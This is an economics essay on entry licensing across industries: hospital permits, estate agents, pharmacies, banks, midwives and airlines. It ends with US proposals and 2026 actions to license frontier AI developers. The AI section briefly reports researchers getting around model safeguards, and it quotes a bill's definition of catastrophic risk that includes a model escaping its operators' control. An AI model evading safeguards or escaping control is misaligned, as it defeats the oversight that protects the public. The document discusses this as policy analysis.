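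Other effects were minor or uncertain. Patients travelled 2.3 fewer miles on average, which Cutler and colleagues value at about $7.50 each. New programmes performed 160 operations a year, compared with 349 at older ones, and hospitals that perform fewer operations tend to have worse results. However, patients became more likely to have a surgeon who performed at least 100 operations a year, so the net effect on safety is unclear.

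### What else the hospital permits protected

Supporters of permits also argue that hospitals use profitable operations to pay for care that loses money. In Pennsylvania, patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, made up 15% of admissions at hospitals that already offered bypass surgery and 10% at those that started offering it later. Losing bypass patients could have forced the established hospitals to cut other services. Their profit margins were negative for much of the late 1990s, but they were profitable again by 2002. Cutler and colleagues found no significant link between these hospitals' margins and new entry nearby.

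*The Causal Effect of Repealing Certificate-of-Need Laws for Ambulatory Surgical Centers* (2024) examined states that stopped requiring permits for these centres, where patients have an operation and go home the same day. Repeal increased the number of surgical centres, which compete with hospitals. There was no sign that it caused rural hospitals to close, though they might be more vulnerable to the competition than other hospitals.

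The result is evidence against one common defence of the permits, but the number of clinics measures access, not welfare. Pennsylvania also gained many new bypass programmes, and researchers needed data on operations, surgeons and deaths to find out whether the programmes were worth their cost. Markus Bjoerkheim, who co-wrote the surgical-centre study, works at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours deregulation. *The Impact of Deregulation on Long-Term Acute Care Hospitals* (Bjoerkheim and Melad, 2025), another Mercatus study, describes permit laws as barriers that keep out new providers.

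A summary of the surgical-centre study from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the evidence that permit laws reduce access, raise costs and lower quality "overwhelming", but acknowledges that most of it shows only correlation. That verdict goes too far for hospitals. Permit laws seem to keep new competitors out, but there is little evidence that they raise hospitals' prices or profits. These laws remain common. *After CON*, a law review article whose authors campaign for reform, reports that 24 states require a permit for a surgical centre and 22 for open-heart surgery.

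### Estate agents and the fixed commission

In the United States, estate agents have typically charged the seller about 6% of the price of a house. Selling a house for $400,000 takes little more work than selling one for $200,000, but brings in twice the commission. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the trade as apparently a cartel, since the rate hardly varies between places or over time. Entry is easy. In Massachusetts in 2007, a salesperson had to take 24 hours of classes and pass a written exam.

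Suppose 1,000 houses a year sell in a town for $400,000 each. If agents charge 6%, they collect $24 million a year in commissions. If people keep becoming agents until average earnings fall to the $60,000 a year they could make elsewhere, the town will have 400 agents. A town with the same number of sales at $200,000 each will have only 200. The first town's extra 200 agents don't increase the number of houses sold, and the economy loses the $12 million a year they could have produced in other jobs.

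The government could respond with an entry cap or a lower commission. In the expensive town, the results would be as follows.

| Policy | Agents | Earnings per agent | Sellers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% commission, free entry | 400 | $60,000 | $24 million |
| 6% commission, cap of 200 agents | 200 | $120,000 | $24 million |
| 3% commission, free entry | 200 | $60,000 | $12 million |

Both policies free 200 people for other work. The entire gain of $12 million goes to agents who hold licences if entry is capped, and to people selling houses if the commission is lowered. With the lower commission, nobody earns a rent, so agents have nothing to lobby for except a return to the 6% commission.

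Hsieh and Moretti (2003), in *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?*, compared American cities and found that where housing was more expensive, real estate agents sold fewer houses per hour worked and earned no more in real terms. Higher commissions had therefore not made the typical agent better off. Hsieh and Moretti could not rule out that agents in expensive cities gave better service, which would make the extra hours less wasteful. Buyers there did not spend less time searching, but houses sold faster, which could reflect either better service or stronger demand.

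Barwick and Pathak (2015), in *The costs of free entry*, followed 10,088 real estate agents in the towns around Boston from 1998 to 2007. As house prices rose, the number of active agents grew from 3,840 to a peak of 5,763 in 2005. In towns where competition between agents increased, listed houses were no more likely to sell than the regional trend would predict, and they sold no faster. New agents may even have lowered average service quality, since houses listed by agents with one year of experience were 13% less likely to sell than those listed by agents with nine or more years.

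Barwick and Pathak then used agents' decisions to enter or leave the trade to infer what each year of work cost them, including the wages they gave up elsewhere. They estimated this cost at about 80% of agents' commission income. In simulations using that estimate, halving the commission would have reduced the number of agents by 40%, and each remaining agent would have sold 73% more houses. Society would have saved 23% of all commissions, or about $950 million over the decade. Sellers would have saved roughly $2 billion, but more than half of that is money the agents would have lost.

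Barwick and Pathak also simulated a milder change, in which agents' average pay stayed at its 1998 level instead of rising with house prices. There would have been 24% fewer agents, and society would have saved an amount equal to 13% of commissions. A third simulation left commissions unchanged but gave clients information on agents' past results. This shifted business towards experienced agents and discouraged beginners from entering, which also reduced waste. Publishing sales records is far easier than controlling prices, though it would make it harder for beginners to win a first client.

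The size of these savings depends on rough assumptions. The data did not include commissions for sellers' agents, so Barwick and Pathak assumed a total rate of 5%, split equally between the seller's and buyer's agents. They also could not identify part-time agents, who give up less than a full-time wage, although they used the model to try to infer forgone earnings from agents' behaviour. Neither problem affects the finding that having more agents did not help houses sell.

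In 2024, the National Association of Realtors, the main American trade body, settled lawsuits brought by home sellers over commissions. It agreed to stop agents from advertising fees for buyers' agents on the shared listing platforms, and to require buyers to sign a written agreement with their agent before touring a home. Both changes give clients more opportunity to bargain. But the settlement does not set a lower rate, so clients who accept the customary percentage will pay as much as before. Small reductions would have little effect on the number of agents, since a fall from 5% to 4.75% is a tenth of the cut that Barwick and Pathak simulated. If rates fall a long way, their model predicts that many agents will leave, with no need for a limit on licences.

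### Pharmacies with a guaranteed margin

Estate agents have a customary price and nearly free entry. In many countries, the government sets a high markup for pharmacies and keeps new ones out of areas that already have one. In *Entry and regulation*, Schaumans and Verboven (2008) studied how these two pharmacy policies work together. They modelled where pharmacies and doctors choose to open and applied the model to Belgium, where the rules were typical of those in many European countries.

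They found that the entry rules had cut the number of pharmacies by more than half. The rules had also reduced the number of doctors by about 7%, even though they did not apply to doctors. Doctors benefit from having a pharmacy nearby, so limiting pharmacies made some places less attractive to them. The theorems treat each market separately, so they would not account for this effect.

With a guaranteed high markup, unlimited entry would more than double the number of pharmacies without making medicines any cheaper, so a rule that removes half of them need not leave customers much worse off. As with estate agents, the newcomers' costs would use up the margin, whereas the limit leaves it to the existing owners as rent. Considered on its own, the entry rule is defensible because it corrects a problem that the government's markup creates.

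Schaumans and Verboven therefore considered removing the entry rules and lowering the markup at the same time. Their model predicted that this would shift a large amount of rent from pharmacies to consumers without making pharmacies less available. They concluded that the public-interest case for the existing system "has no empirical support", though this conclusion rests on a model rather than the record of a reform. In practice, a government that freed entry first and lowered the markup years later would attract many new pharmacies that could not survive the cut.

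### Who controlled entry, and how many firms they let in

Excess entry was most serious where new firms did not push the price down. Custom fixed the price of an estate agent's services, and regulation fixed a pharmacy's markup. Medicare set the rate for most bypass operations in Pennsylvania, so extra programmes there were worth their cost only if they improved care. In French food retailing, where stores set their own prices, more entry lowered them. A government worried about too many firms should therefore first find out why the price isn't falling. If a rule or an agreement among sellers is holding the price up, removing that rule or agreement is usually better than limiting entry, because it reduces waste without creating a rent. The solution is less obvious in hospital care, where insurance weakens patients' interest in price and someone has to set a rate.

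Who decides on entry also matters. France gave shopkeepers nine of the twenty votes on the boards that decided on entry, and the boards' decisions protected firms already in the market, although not always the small ones parliament meant to protect. In Pennsylvania, the state issued the permits, and dropping them made little difference to welfare. Two cases are too few to establish that state officials decide better than competitors, but they are unlikely to do worse.

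None of these rules came from a calculation of the best number of firms. Pennsylvania may have been fairly close to that number, since welfare was about the same with 43 programmes as with 63. Similarly, welfare in the earlier Cournot example changed little between two firms and four. Belgium's entry limits seem to have left roughly as many pharmacies as a free market with a lower markup would support, so the main fault was the price. Nobody has estimated the right number of large stores for France, and a board that votes on one store at a time has no reason to do so.

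## Licences meant to protect safety and quality: predictions and results

French zoning boards and Pennsylvania's permit officials could turn away a competent applicant because they thought the market already had enough sellers. Under a safety licence, officials turn away only applicants who fail a standard. Economists have proposed two ways licensing could make a market safer. A standard can remove bad suppliers whom customers cannot recognise, and this works however many suppliers pass. A profitable licence also gives its holder something to lose by behaving badly, but this requires lasting profits, which competition tends to remove.

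### When buyers cannot judge quality

Suppose half the roofers in a town are good and half are bad. A good roof is worth 100 to the customer and a bad one 20. A good roofer gives up 70 of other earnings to do the job, and a bad one 10. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, 60, so the good roofers leave the trade. Customers realise who is left, and the price falls to 20. For each pair of roofers, one good and one bad, society gains only 10. If a free test kept the bad roofers out, the good ones would return and the gain would be 30.

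This is a simplified version of Leland's argument in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). He showed that quality tends to deteriorate when sellers know more about it than buyers. A minimum standard then raises welfare in some markets, though generally not to the highest level possible. The blog Healthcare Economist, which summarises the model, lists one condition that favours a standard as good quality being cheap to provide.

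A government could also use certification, which means publishing the test results and letting everyone work. In the example, good roofers then charge 100, bad ones charge 20 to customers who want a cheap roof, and the gain rises to 40, which is more than under a ban. According to Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would probably be the better policy. But certification protects only the buyer. If bad roofs drop tiles on passers-by, a customer who knows this may still choose the cheap roof, and then there is a case for a ban.

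Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Suppose a harder exam made each roof worth 2 more to its owner but excluded so many roofers that the price rose by 15. Customers would lose 13 on every roof they still bought, while the roofers who passed would gain 15 on each. The profession would favour the exam even if the loss from roofs no longer bought exceeded the total gain in quality.

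The case for a ban depends on good suppliers leaving the market without one. If good roofers could earn only 50 elsewhere, they would stay at a price of 60. The gain per pair would then be 60 without any rule and 50 with a ban, which would only remove cheap roofs. The economist Jonathan Berk raised a related objection, telling Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) that prices already fall to reflect the presence of charlatans, and that standards which force them out reduce competition and make services more expensive. In the model he built with his co-author, consumers end up worse off.

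In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed with Leland that hidden quality is a general problem and that a standard may or may not help. But when he assumed decreasing opportunity costs for suppliers, quality was no longer generally too low and licensing was no longer always desirable. Hidden quality alone is therefore not enough to justify a licence, and it is also necessary to find out what good and bad suppliers would do without one.

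### What a licensee has to lose

The second argument concerns charter value, the future profit a firm would lose if it lost its licence. In the running example, a firm with one of four free licences earns a rent of 3 a year. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, the licence is worth 30. Suppose that cutting corners on safety would give the firm a 5% chance each year of losing the licence. The expected loss is 5% of 30, or 1.5 a year, so the firm will refuse any shortcut that saves it less than that.

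| Licences | Yearly rent per firm | Value of one licence | Largest yearly saving deterred | Value of all licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 30 | 1.5 | 120 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 53 | 2.6 | 158 |
| 2 | 10.11 | 101 | 5.1 | 202 |
| 1 | 24.00 | 240 | 12.0 | 240 |

Fewer licences make each holder more careful, but they also make each licence more valuable, so incumbents gain more from capturing the regulator. The 3 a year that deters a holder from taking shortcuts also rewards an incumbent for persuading the government to limit entry. A regulator who believes in charter value has a respectable reason to grant the limits that incumbents want.

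Inspection can partly substitute for limiting licences. With four licences, raising the chance of losing one from 5% to 17% deters as much as halving the number of licences would. Inspection costs money but doesn't raise prices. The threat of losing a licence is also more credible when there are more firms. Closing one of four firms lowers welfare only from 44 to 43.9 until a replacement arrives, while closing one of two creates a monopoly and lowers welfare from 42.4 to 36.5, so both firms know the regulator will hesitate.

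The table assumes that a firm that loses its licence can recover its set-up cost by selling its premises. If it can't, some deterrent remains even under free entry, because the firm also loses the income that was paying off that cost. In the example, that income is 1 a year and worth 10, so even a firm earning no rent would refuse shortcuts that save less than 0.5.

Charter value has another limit, because a firm weighs the saving from a shortcut against its own loss and ignores the harm to victims. In a market with four licences, a firm benefits from a shortcut that saves it 2 a year, even if the shortcut exposes people outside the market to expected harm of 100.

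### Why profitable banks might be safer

Economists developed the argument mainly for banks. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000), modelled a bank that can lend prudently or gamble. The gamble has a lower expected return, but if it succeeds the bank keeps a large profit. If it fails, the deposit insurer bears the loss and the regulator closes the bank. The bank lends prudently as long as the extra profit from one period's gamble is less than the chance of failure multiplied by the bank's future profits. Competition shrinks those future profits by pushing up the interest that banks pay depositors, and if it is intense enough, every bank gambles.

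The usual remedy is to make shareholders put more of their own money into the bank, so that they lose it if the gamble fails. But this capital is expensive, and paying for it every year reduces the future profits that make the bank cautious.

The running example shows both effects. Suppose each of the four firms must deposit 20, which it forfeits if it loses its licence, and that tying up this money costs it 1 a year. Its rent falls to 2, so the licence is worth 20, and with the deposit the firm has 40 at stake instead of 30. But if the firm discounts the future at only 4%, the rule cuts the licence's value from 75 to 50. With the deposit, the firm then has 70 at stake instead of 75, so it is less careful than before. Hellmann and colleagues prove the equivalent result for banks that care enough about the future.

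Their preferred policy combines a capital requirement with a ceiling on deposit interest rates, which protects profits without limiting the number of banks. They found that entry restrictions would also raise future profits but could not produce an efficient outcome, because each bank would still bid too much for its rivals' depositors. But American banks under such ceilings in the 1960s and 1970s competed through gifts, advertising and new branches instead of interest, which used up part of the profit.

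### Charging once or charging every year

A government can remove the windfall from a licence and still deter shortcuts, but only if it collects the money at the start. Suppose it charges each firm a non-refundable 30 on entry. The fourth firm then just breaks even over its life, so it gains nothing by lobbying for the licence. Once it has paid, however, it will earn 3 a year only if it keeps the licence. Losing the licence would still cost it 30, so it still refuses any shortcut that saves less than 1.5.

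A yearly fee of 3 has the same value to the state but no deterrent effect, because the firm has nothing left after paying it and so loses nothing if the regulator closes it. A yearly fee of 2.13, which would just compensate consumers, leaves the firm 0.87 a year. That makes the licence worth 8.7, which deters savings of only about 0.4. A single payment of 21.3 raises the same amount and keeps the whole deterrent.

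Hellmann and colleagues suggest such a fee where new banks would otherwise enter until competition removed the profits that keep banks prudent. The fee should raise a bank's total entry cost to the value of its future profits. In the example, a fifth firm's yearly profit of 1.78 is worth 17.8, so a fee of 30 keeps it out.

An up-front payment removes firms' reason to lobby for a new barrier, but once they have paid, they have a reason to lobby to keep it. If the government later let a fifth firm in for less, each of the four existing licences would fall in value from 30 to 17.8, and the four firms together would pay up to 49 to prevent it. They could also say, with some justification, that the government had sold them licences and then devalued them.

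Large payments also favour firms that can borrow, as the German mobile auction suggested. A firm left short of cash by the payment might also be more tempted to cut corners, which would work against the deterrent.

### Banks in small American towns

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested the charter-value argument on American banks. He wanted to explain why deposit insurance worked well for decades and then ran into trouble in the early 1980s. In the working-paper version, his data cover 85 large banking firms from 1970 to 1986. According to Hellmann and colleagues, he found that reforms that increased competition were associated with lower future profits for banks and more failures. But much else changed in American banking in those years, including interest rates and the kinds of business banks could do.

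The effects of competition on banks are hard to separate from other influences. A thriving town, for example, may attract new banks and new borrowing at the same time, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) addressed this problem using the banking laws of the late nineteenth century. Founders of a national bank had to raise at least $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, and $100,000 in a town of between 6,000 and 50,000. The latest census determined which requirement applied.

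A town with a census population of 6,100 was therefore harder for a new bank to enter than a town of 5,900, although the two were otherwise much alike. Existing banks did not have to raise more capital when their town crossed the population threshold, so any difference in their behaviour on either side of it was probably due to the change in potential competition. There was also no central bank, deposit insurance or prospect of a government rescue that could have affected their behaviour. Carlson and colleagues used the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890 and followed banks for the decade after each. Almost all the towns had only one or two national banks. The capital requirement clearly constrained entry, since more than two-thirds of new banks opened with exactly the minimum.

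Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, reran the analysis and reproduced nearly all the published figures. Towns just above the line gained 0.21 to 0.27 fewer national banks over the decade than towns just below it, or about one fewer for every four towns. Existing banks in the towns above the line expanded their lending by 12 to 15 percentage points less, when average growth was 27 percent. They were also about 8 percentage points less likely to fail.

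This strongly supports the prediction that protected banks are safer, though the size of the effect is doubtful. Only 4% of banks in the sample failed in a decade, so a fall of 8 points is possible only if banks just below the line failed at least twice as often as the average. The estimate comes from a few hundred banks near the line, so a handful of failures could change it considerably. In a 2019 draft of the study, the difference was 5 points. The results on lending are less robust, since most lose statistical significance when Calef and colleagues drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end.

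Charter value may not be the only explanation. Existing banks above the line also lent less in towns where the number of competitors never changed, and they slowed their lending soon after the census. Carlson and colleagues suggest that banks below the line were lending heavily to discourage newcomers. Some of these banks may have failed because of that lending rather than because they had little future profit to protect.

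Places above the line had safer banks, but ten years after a census they also had lower farm output per person and, after 1880, less capital in manufacturing. The study doesn't calculate whether the failures avoided were worth the growth lost. It suggests that regulators can sincerely share the incumbents' point of view and be partly right. In 1876 Jay Knox, the official in charge of national banks, argued that small new banks in large cities tended to weaken the existing ones.

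Other research on banks is mixed. Carlson and colleagues cite a study of American states that found banks became safer after states let them open more branches. In theory, competition can also reduce risk by lowering the interest that borrowers pay, which gives them less reason to take risks themselves. The census study has the cleaner design, but its evidence comes from small towns where one more bank could turn a monopoly into a duopoly. One more bank would probably matter much less in a large city that already had ten.

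### Midwives

The best evidence that a safety licence can save lives comes from childbirth. In the early twentieth century many American women gave birth with a midwife's help, and in many places anyone could call herself a midwife. Between 1900 and 1940 states and cities passed midwifery laws at different times and with different provisions. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used those differences to compare maternal deaths before and after each law with deaths in places that had not changed their rules.

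Requiring midwives to hold a licence reduced maternal mortality by 7% to 8%. For most of this period, six or seven American mothers died for every 1,000 births, so licensing prevented about one death in every 2,000 births. Anderson and colleagues also found weaker evidence of a modest fall in infant deaths. They call their estimates the strongest evidence so far that licensing can improve consumers' health.

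The conditions were close to those in Leland's model. A mother could hardly judge a midwife's skill or hygiene beforehand, and a mistake could kill her. Hygiene and basic training could also prevent many of the deaths, so there was a lot of room for improvement. A similar licence today would start from a much lower death rate.

Kiser (2024) studied American states that began to license midwives who are not nurses, in a job-market paper on home births from 1989 to 2021. Home births rose by 20% to 30%, and she found little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. These laws widened women's choice of provider, whereas the early licensing laws put conditions on a trade that had been open to almost anyone. Whether a licence restricts entry therefore depends on the rule it replaces, and a licence with a reasonable test allows more entry where the law had previously closed the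 market.

### Plumbers, painters and other licensed workers

Most licensed work is less dangerous than delivering babies. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied an online platform where Americans hire people for home improvements. The data covered more than a million requests from 2015, according to the trade magazine JLC. The platform checked workers' licences and then displayed the result on their profiles, so the working-paper version could compare customers' choices before and after the result appeared.

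Customers paid far more attention to a worker's reviews and price than to whether the worker had a licence. A separate survey of consumers showed the same pattern, so it was not specific to the platform. The researchers also compared states and occupations, and found that stricter rules were associated with fewer competitors and higher prices. The working paper found no improvement in customer satisfaction under stricter rules.

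These results are a strong case against a strict licence for painting a fence, since a customer can see whether the painter did a good job and tell the next customer. The case is weaker for electrical work, because reviews measure only what customers notice. A customer may give five stars for wiring that starts a fire ten years later, and the fire may spread to a neighbour who never hired anyone. The comparison between states is also less convincing than the one based on the timing of the display, because states with strict rules may differ in other ways.

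Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas tried to measure the total effect in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023). They compared occupations that some states license and others don't. Where an occupation went from unlicensed to fully licensed, wages were about 15% higher and employment 29% lower. They used a model to infer how much customers valued the licence. When licensing makes work more expensive, customers should cut back less if they think licensed workers are better.

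On this reasoning, the improvement in quality that customers perceived made up for about 80% of the rise in prices. Licensing still reduced the total value that an occupation created for workers and customers by about 12%. Workers bore 70% of the loss, because their higher wages covered only about 60% of the cost of the required training.

That result complicates the simple account of capture, in which the trade gains and its customers lose, because new workers seem to lose too. Existing members can still profit if a law exempts them from the new training, since they get the higher wage without paying for the training. They are also the ones already organised when the legislature considers the law.

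Kleiner and Soltas's estimate applies to occupations that some states license and others don't. Every state licenses surgeons, so the method has no state without licensing to use as a comparison, and the value of licensing surgeons could be much higher. The estimate also relies on customers' own judgement of quality and leaves out harm to third parties. It supports scepticism about licensing occupations where the danger is small enough that some states don't require a licence.

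### Airlines lose one licence and keep the other

American aviation, a model for some later proposals to license AI developers, is a rare case where the effects of an entry cap can be separated from those of a safety licence in the same industry. In the 1970s an airline that wanted to fly between states needed approval from two agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checked its aircraft, crews and maintenance, and certified any airline that met the standard. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had kept out new long-distance carriers since 1938, decided whether the public needed the airline, which routes it could fly and what fares it could charge.

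Airlines that stayed within California or Texas needed no permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board, although federal safety rules applied to them too. They often charged about half as much as interstate airlines for trips of similar length. This comparison helped persuade Congress that the Board was protecting airlines rather than passengers.

The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 phased out the Board's control. The Board lost its power over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over fares a year later, and it closed at the end of 1984. The FAA kept its certification role, and the Department of Transportation took over checking that new airlines had competent managers and enough money to start.

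New airlines entered quickly, and by the mid-1980s the number of certified airlines had more than doubled. People Express began flying in 1981 and America West in 1983, while Southwest expanded beyond Texas. Many of the new airlines did not last, and People Express merged into Continental in 1987. By 1990, mergers and bankruptcies had left the largest airlines with a greater share of national traffic than before the reform, but passengers on a typical route had more airlines to choose from.

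Alfred Kahn, an economist who chaired the Board in 1977 and 1978 and championed the reform, later summarized the results in the *Concise Encyclopedia of Economics*. The average fare per mile, adjusted for inflation, fell by 30% between 1976 and 1990. Kahn credited the reform with only part of this drop, since fares had already been falling, largely because of jets. He wrote that, by the best estimates, fares were 10% to 18% lower than they would have been under the old rules.

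That is much less than the fall of about 40% that Posner's estimate implied. Part of the difference may arise because airlines used revenue from the high fares to pay for extra flights. They could not compete on price, so they competed by scheduling more flights, and in the decade before the reform they filled only a little over half of their seats. After the reform they filled about 60%. The Board's entry cap had therefore failed to prevent duplicated costs, because the existing airlines added the extra flights themselves. Those flights also left the airlines with less profit to lose than the high fares suggest.

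If charter value mattered greatly in aviation, safety should have suffered after deregulation in 1978. Airlines had to cut costs, several were close to bankruptcy, and new companies with little experience were flying passengers. Yet according to Kahn, accident rates between 1979 and 1990 were 20% to 45% lower than before the reform, depending on the measure. He added that low fares had drawn travellers away from the roads, saving more lives than were lost in air crashes.

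Kahn was defending his own reform. Accident rates had been falling for decades as aircraft, engines and navigation improved, so their decline in the 1980s is not evidence that competition made flying safer. They might have fallen faster under the Board's old rules.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), by the economist Nancy Rose, provides direct evidence that an airline's finances affect its safety. Among 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, those with lower profits tended to have more accidents afterwards, especially the smaller ones. This fits the charter-value argument, although an airline short of money may instead cut maintenance simply because it can't pay for it. If Rose is right, fiercer competition probably pushed some airlines towards more risk, and better technology and FAA oversight more than offset the effect.

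The case therefore shows that an industry can become safer without protection from entry, though it does not rule out that protection helps a little. Aviation also had advantages that other industries lack: crashes cannot be hidden, an independent federal board investigates them, and passengers may avoid the airline afterwards. Where accidents are rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to a firm, a safety licensing scheme has to operate without that information.

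Safety licensing also depends on inspectors. ValuJet, a low-fare airline, started flying in 1993 and grew very fast. In May 1996 one of its aircraft crashed in Florida after a fire broke out in the cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board. Federal investigators faulted the airline, its maintenance contractor and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that kind of hold. The FAA grounded ValuJet in June and let it fly again in September. The Civil Aeronautics Board would probably never have admitted ValuJet, but its entry rules would also have confined Southwest to Texas, and Southwest had no fatal accidents in the twentieth century.

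## Proposals to license frontier AI developers since 2023

The FAA certifies airlines, aircraft designs and pilots separately. A government that wants to license frontier AI developers also has to decide what the licence covers.

A company licence would allow a firm to work on frontier models, perhaps after it had shown that it could keep its systems secure. A training licence would cover a single training run, and officials could judge only the company's plans and precautions because the model would not exist yet. A release licence would come later, when officials could test the finished model, but it would not prevent theft of the model during development or damage it does while only the company's staff are using it.

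Each kind of licence also needs a trigger. Most American proposals use the amount of computing used to train a model, and many set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. It would take 100,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, about 12 days to reach that number. A company knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts, so this trigger is easy to apply, but it measures danger only indirectly. A model's capabilities are a better guide to danger, but nobody can measure them until the model exists. A trigger based on revenue or spending spares small firms, although a small firm's model could do just as much damage.

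The proposals differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. Some would require a licence, which keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, so delays hold back safe models. Others would let a company release a model unless officials block it, so delays let dangerous models through.

### From licences to testing, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency would be able to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards.

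Two months later, Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors set out a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons not to rely on penalties after the event: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and models can spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting to the government, and some means of enforcement. One enforcement option was to require a licence to release or even develop a model, but they warned that this could slow innovation and favour established companies.

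In September 2023 senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a law. Under it, an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, a company would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents.

None of these licensing proposals became law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations but did not require approval for them, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A bill in the 2023–2024 US Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power.

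Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with a bill for compulsory testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. The reported terms do not include a pass mark. If the bill has none, it is weaker than a safety licence, because a company could release a model that had done badly in the tests.

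### A voluntary order and an export licence

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release if the model's hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. An earlier draft had allowed the government up to 90 days. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release.

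Within two weeks the government had instead used export controls to take two models off the market. After researchers found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department told the company by letter that it needed an export licence for them, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. An export licence concerns access by foreigners, but a company that cannot tell which of its users are foreign may have to shut everyone out. Anthropic halted access on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

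The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties questioned the legal basis for the action against Anthropic, and that a legal technology firm sued. When the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, it kept the right to "reevaluate" them.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, called the result a de facto licensing regime. In his Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done*, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He expected officials to refuse every request until they had a safety standard. That prediction was wrong for Anthropic's models, as access to them returned within weeks.

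His main complaint still holds. A safety licence needs a stated standard, and in June there was none, so Anthropic needed permission that officials could give or withhold as they chose. A company in that position can't tell whether better safeguards or better relations with the government would get its model released. The tollbooth theory of regulation concerns this kind of discretion, although nothing in the record suggests that anyone asked Anthropic for a favour.

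### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill to follow is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Its duties increase with the size of the developer.

Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when releasing it and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years, would also need a published safety plan and a yearly outside audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to hire an independent verification organisation to assess whether its precautions were good enough.

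One clause of the bill creates a register of large developers, though it resembles a company licence. A large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds to reject a complete one. The fee covers the cost of running the register and is far too small to limit the number of developers. If the register cost $5 million a year and only five companies paid, each would owe $1 million, a trivial sum for a firm with $1 billion of recent AI spending.

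The real licences in the bill go to the verification organisations, which must prove that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate. The bill doesn't limit the number of licences. Each organisation must report at least every six months on the companies it assesses. It can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the threat of losing the licence would be their main reason to be careful. By the charter-value argument, that threat would be weak if fierce competition left verifiers with little profit to lose.

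A verifier cannot stop a release itself, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon or cyberattack, committing a serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its operators' control.

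The Secretary could first issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, before any technical assessment. The company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. Until a final order replaced the provisional one, however, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. A model could therefore be off the market more than twice as long as Anthropic's were in June before a judge considered whether the evidence was good enough. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new written finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

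This would be the only way for any part of the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control action like the one in June would be unenforceable if it were based on such a risk.

The bill therefore gives the Secretary a strong power to stop a model but does not require developers to get approval before releasing one. It would also prevent states from introducing such a requirement. It bars them from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside assessment of catastrophic risk, and it defines those duties to include any certification or approval as a condition of release.

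### Anthropic's draft and the other plans of 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had responded to the June order by calling for mandatory third-party testing. He wanted a federal agency to play a role like the FAA's in aviation. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body, which raises the question of how independent it could be.

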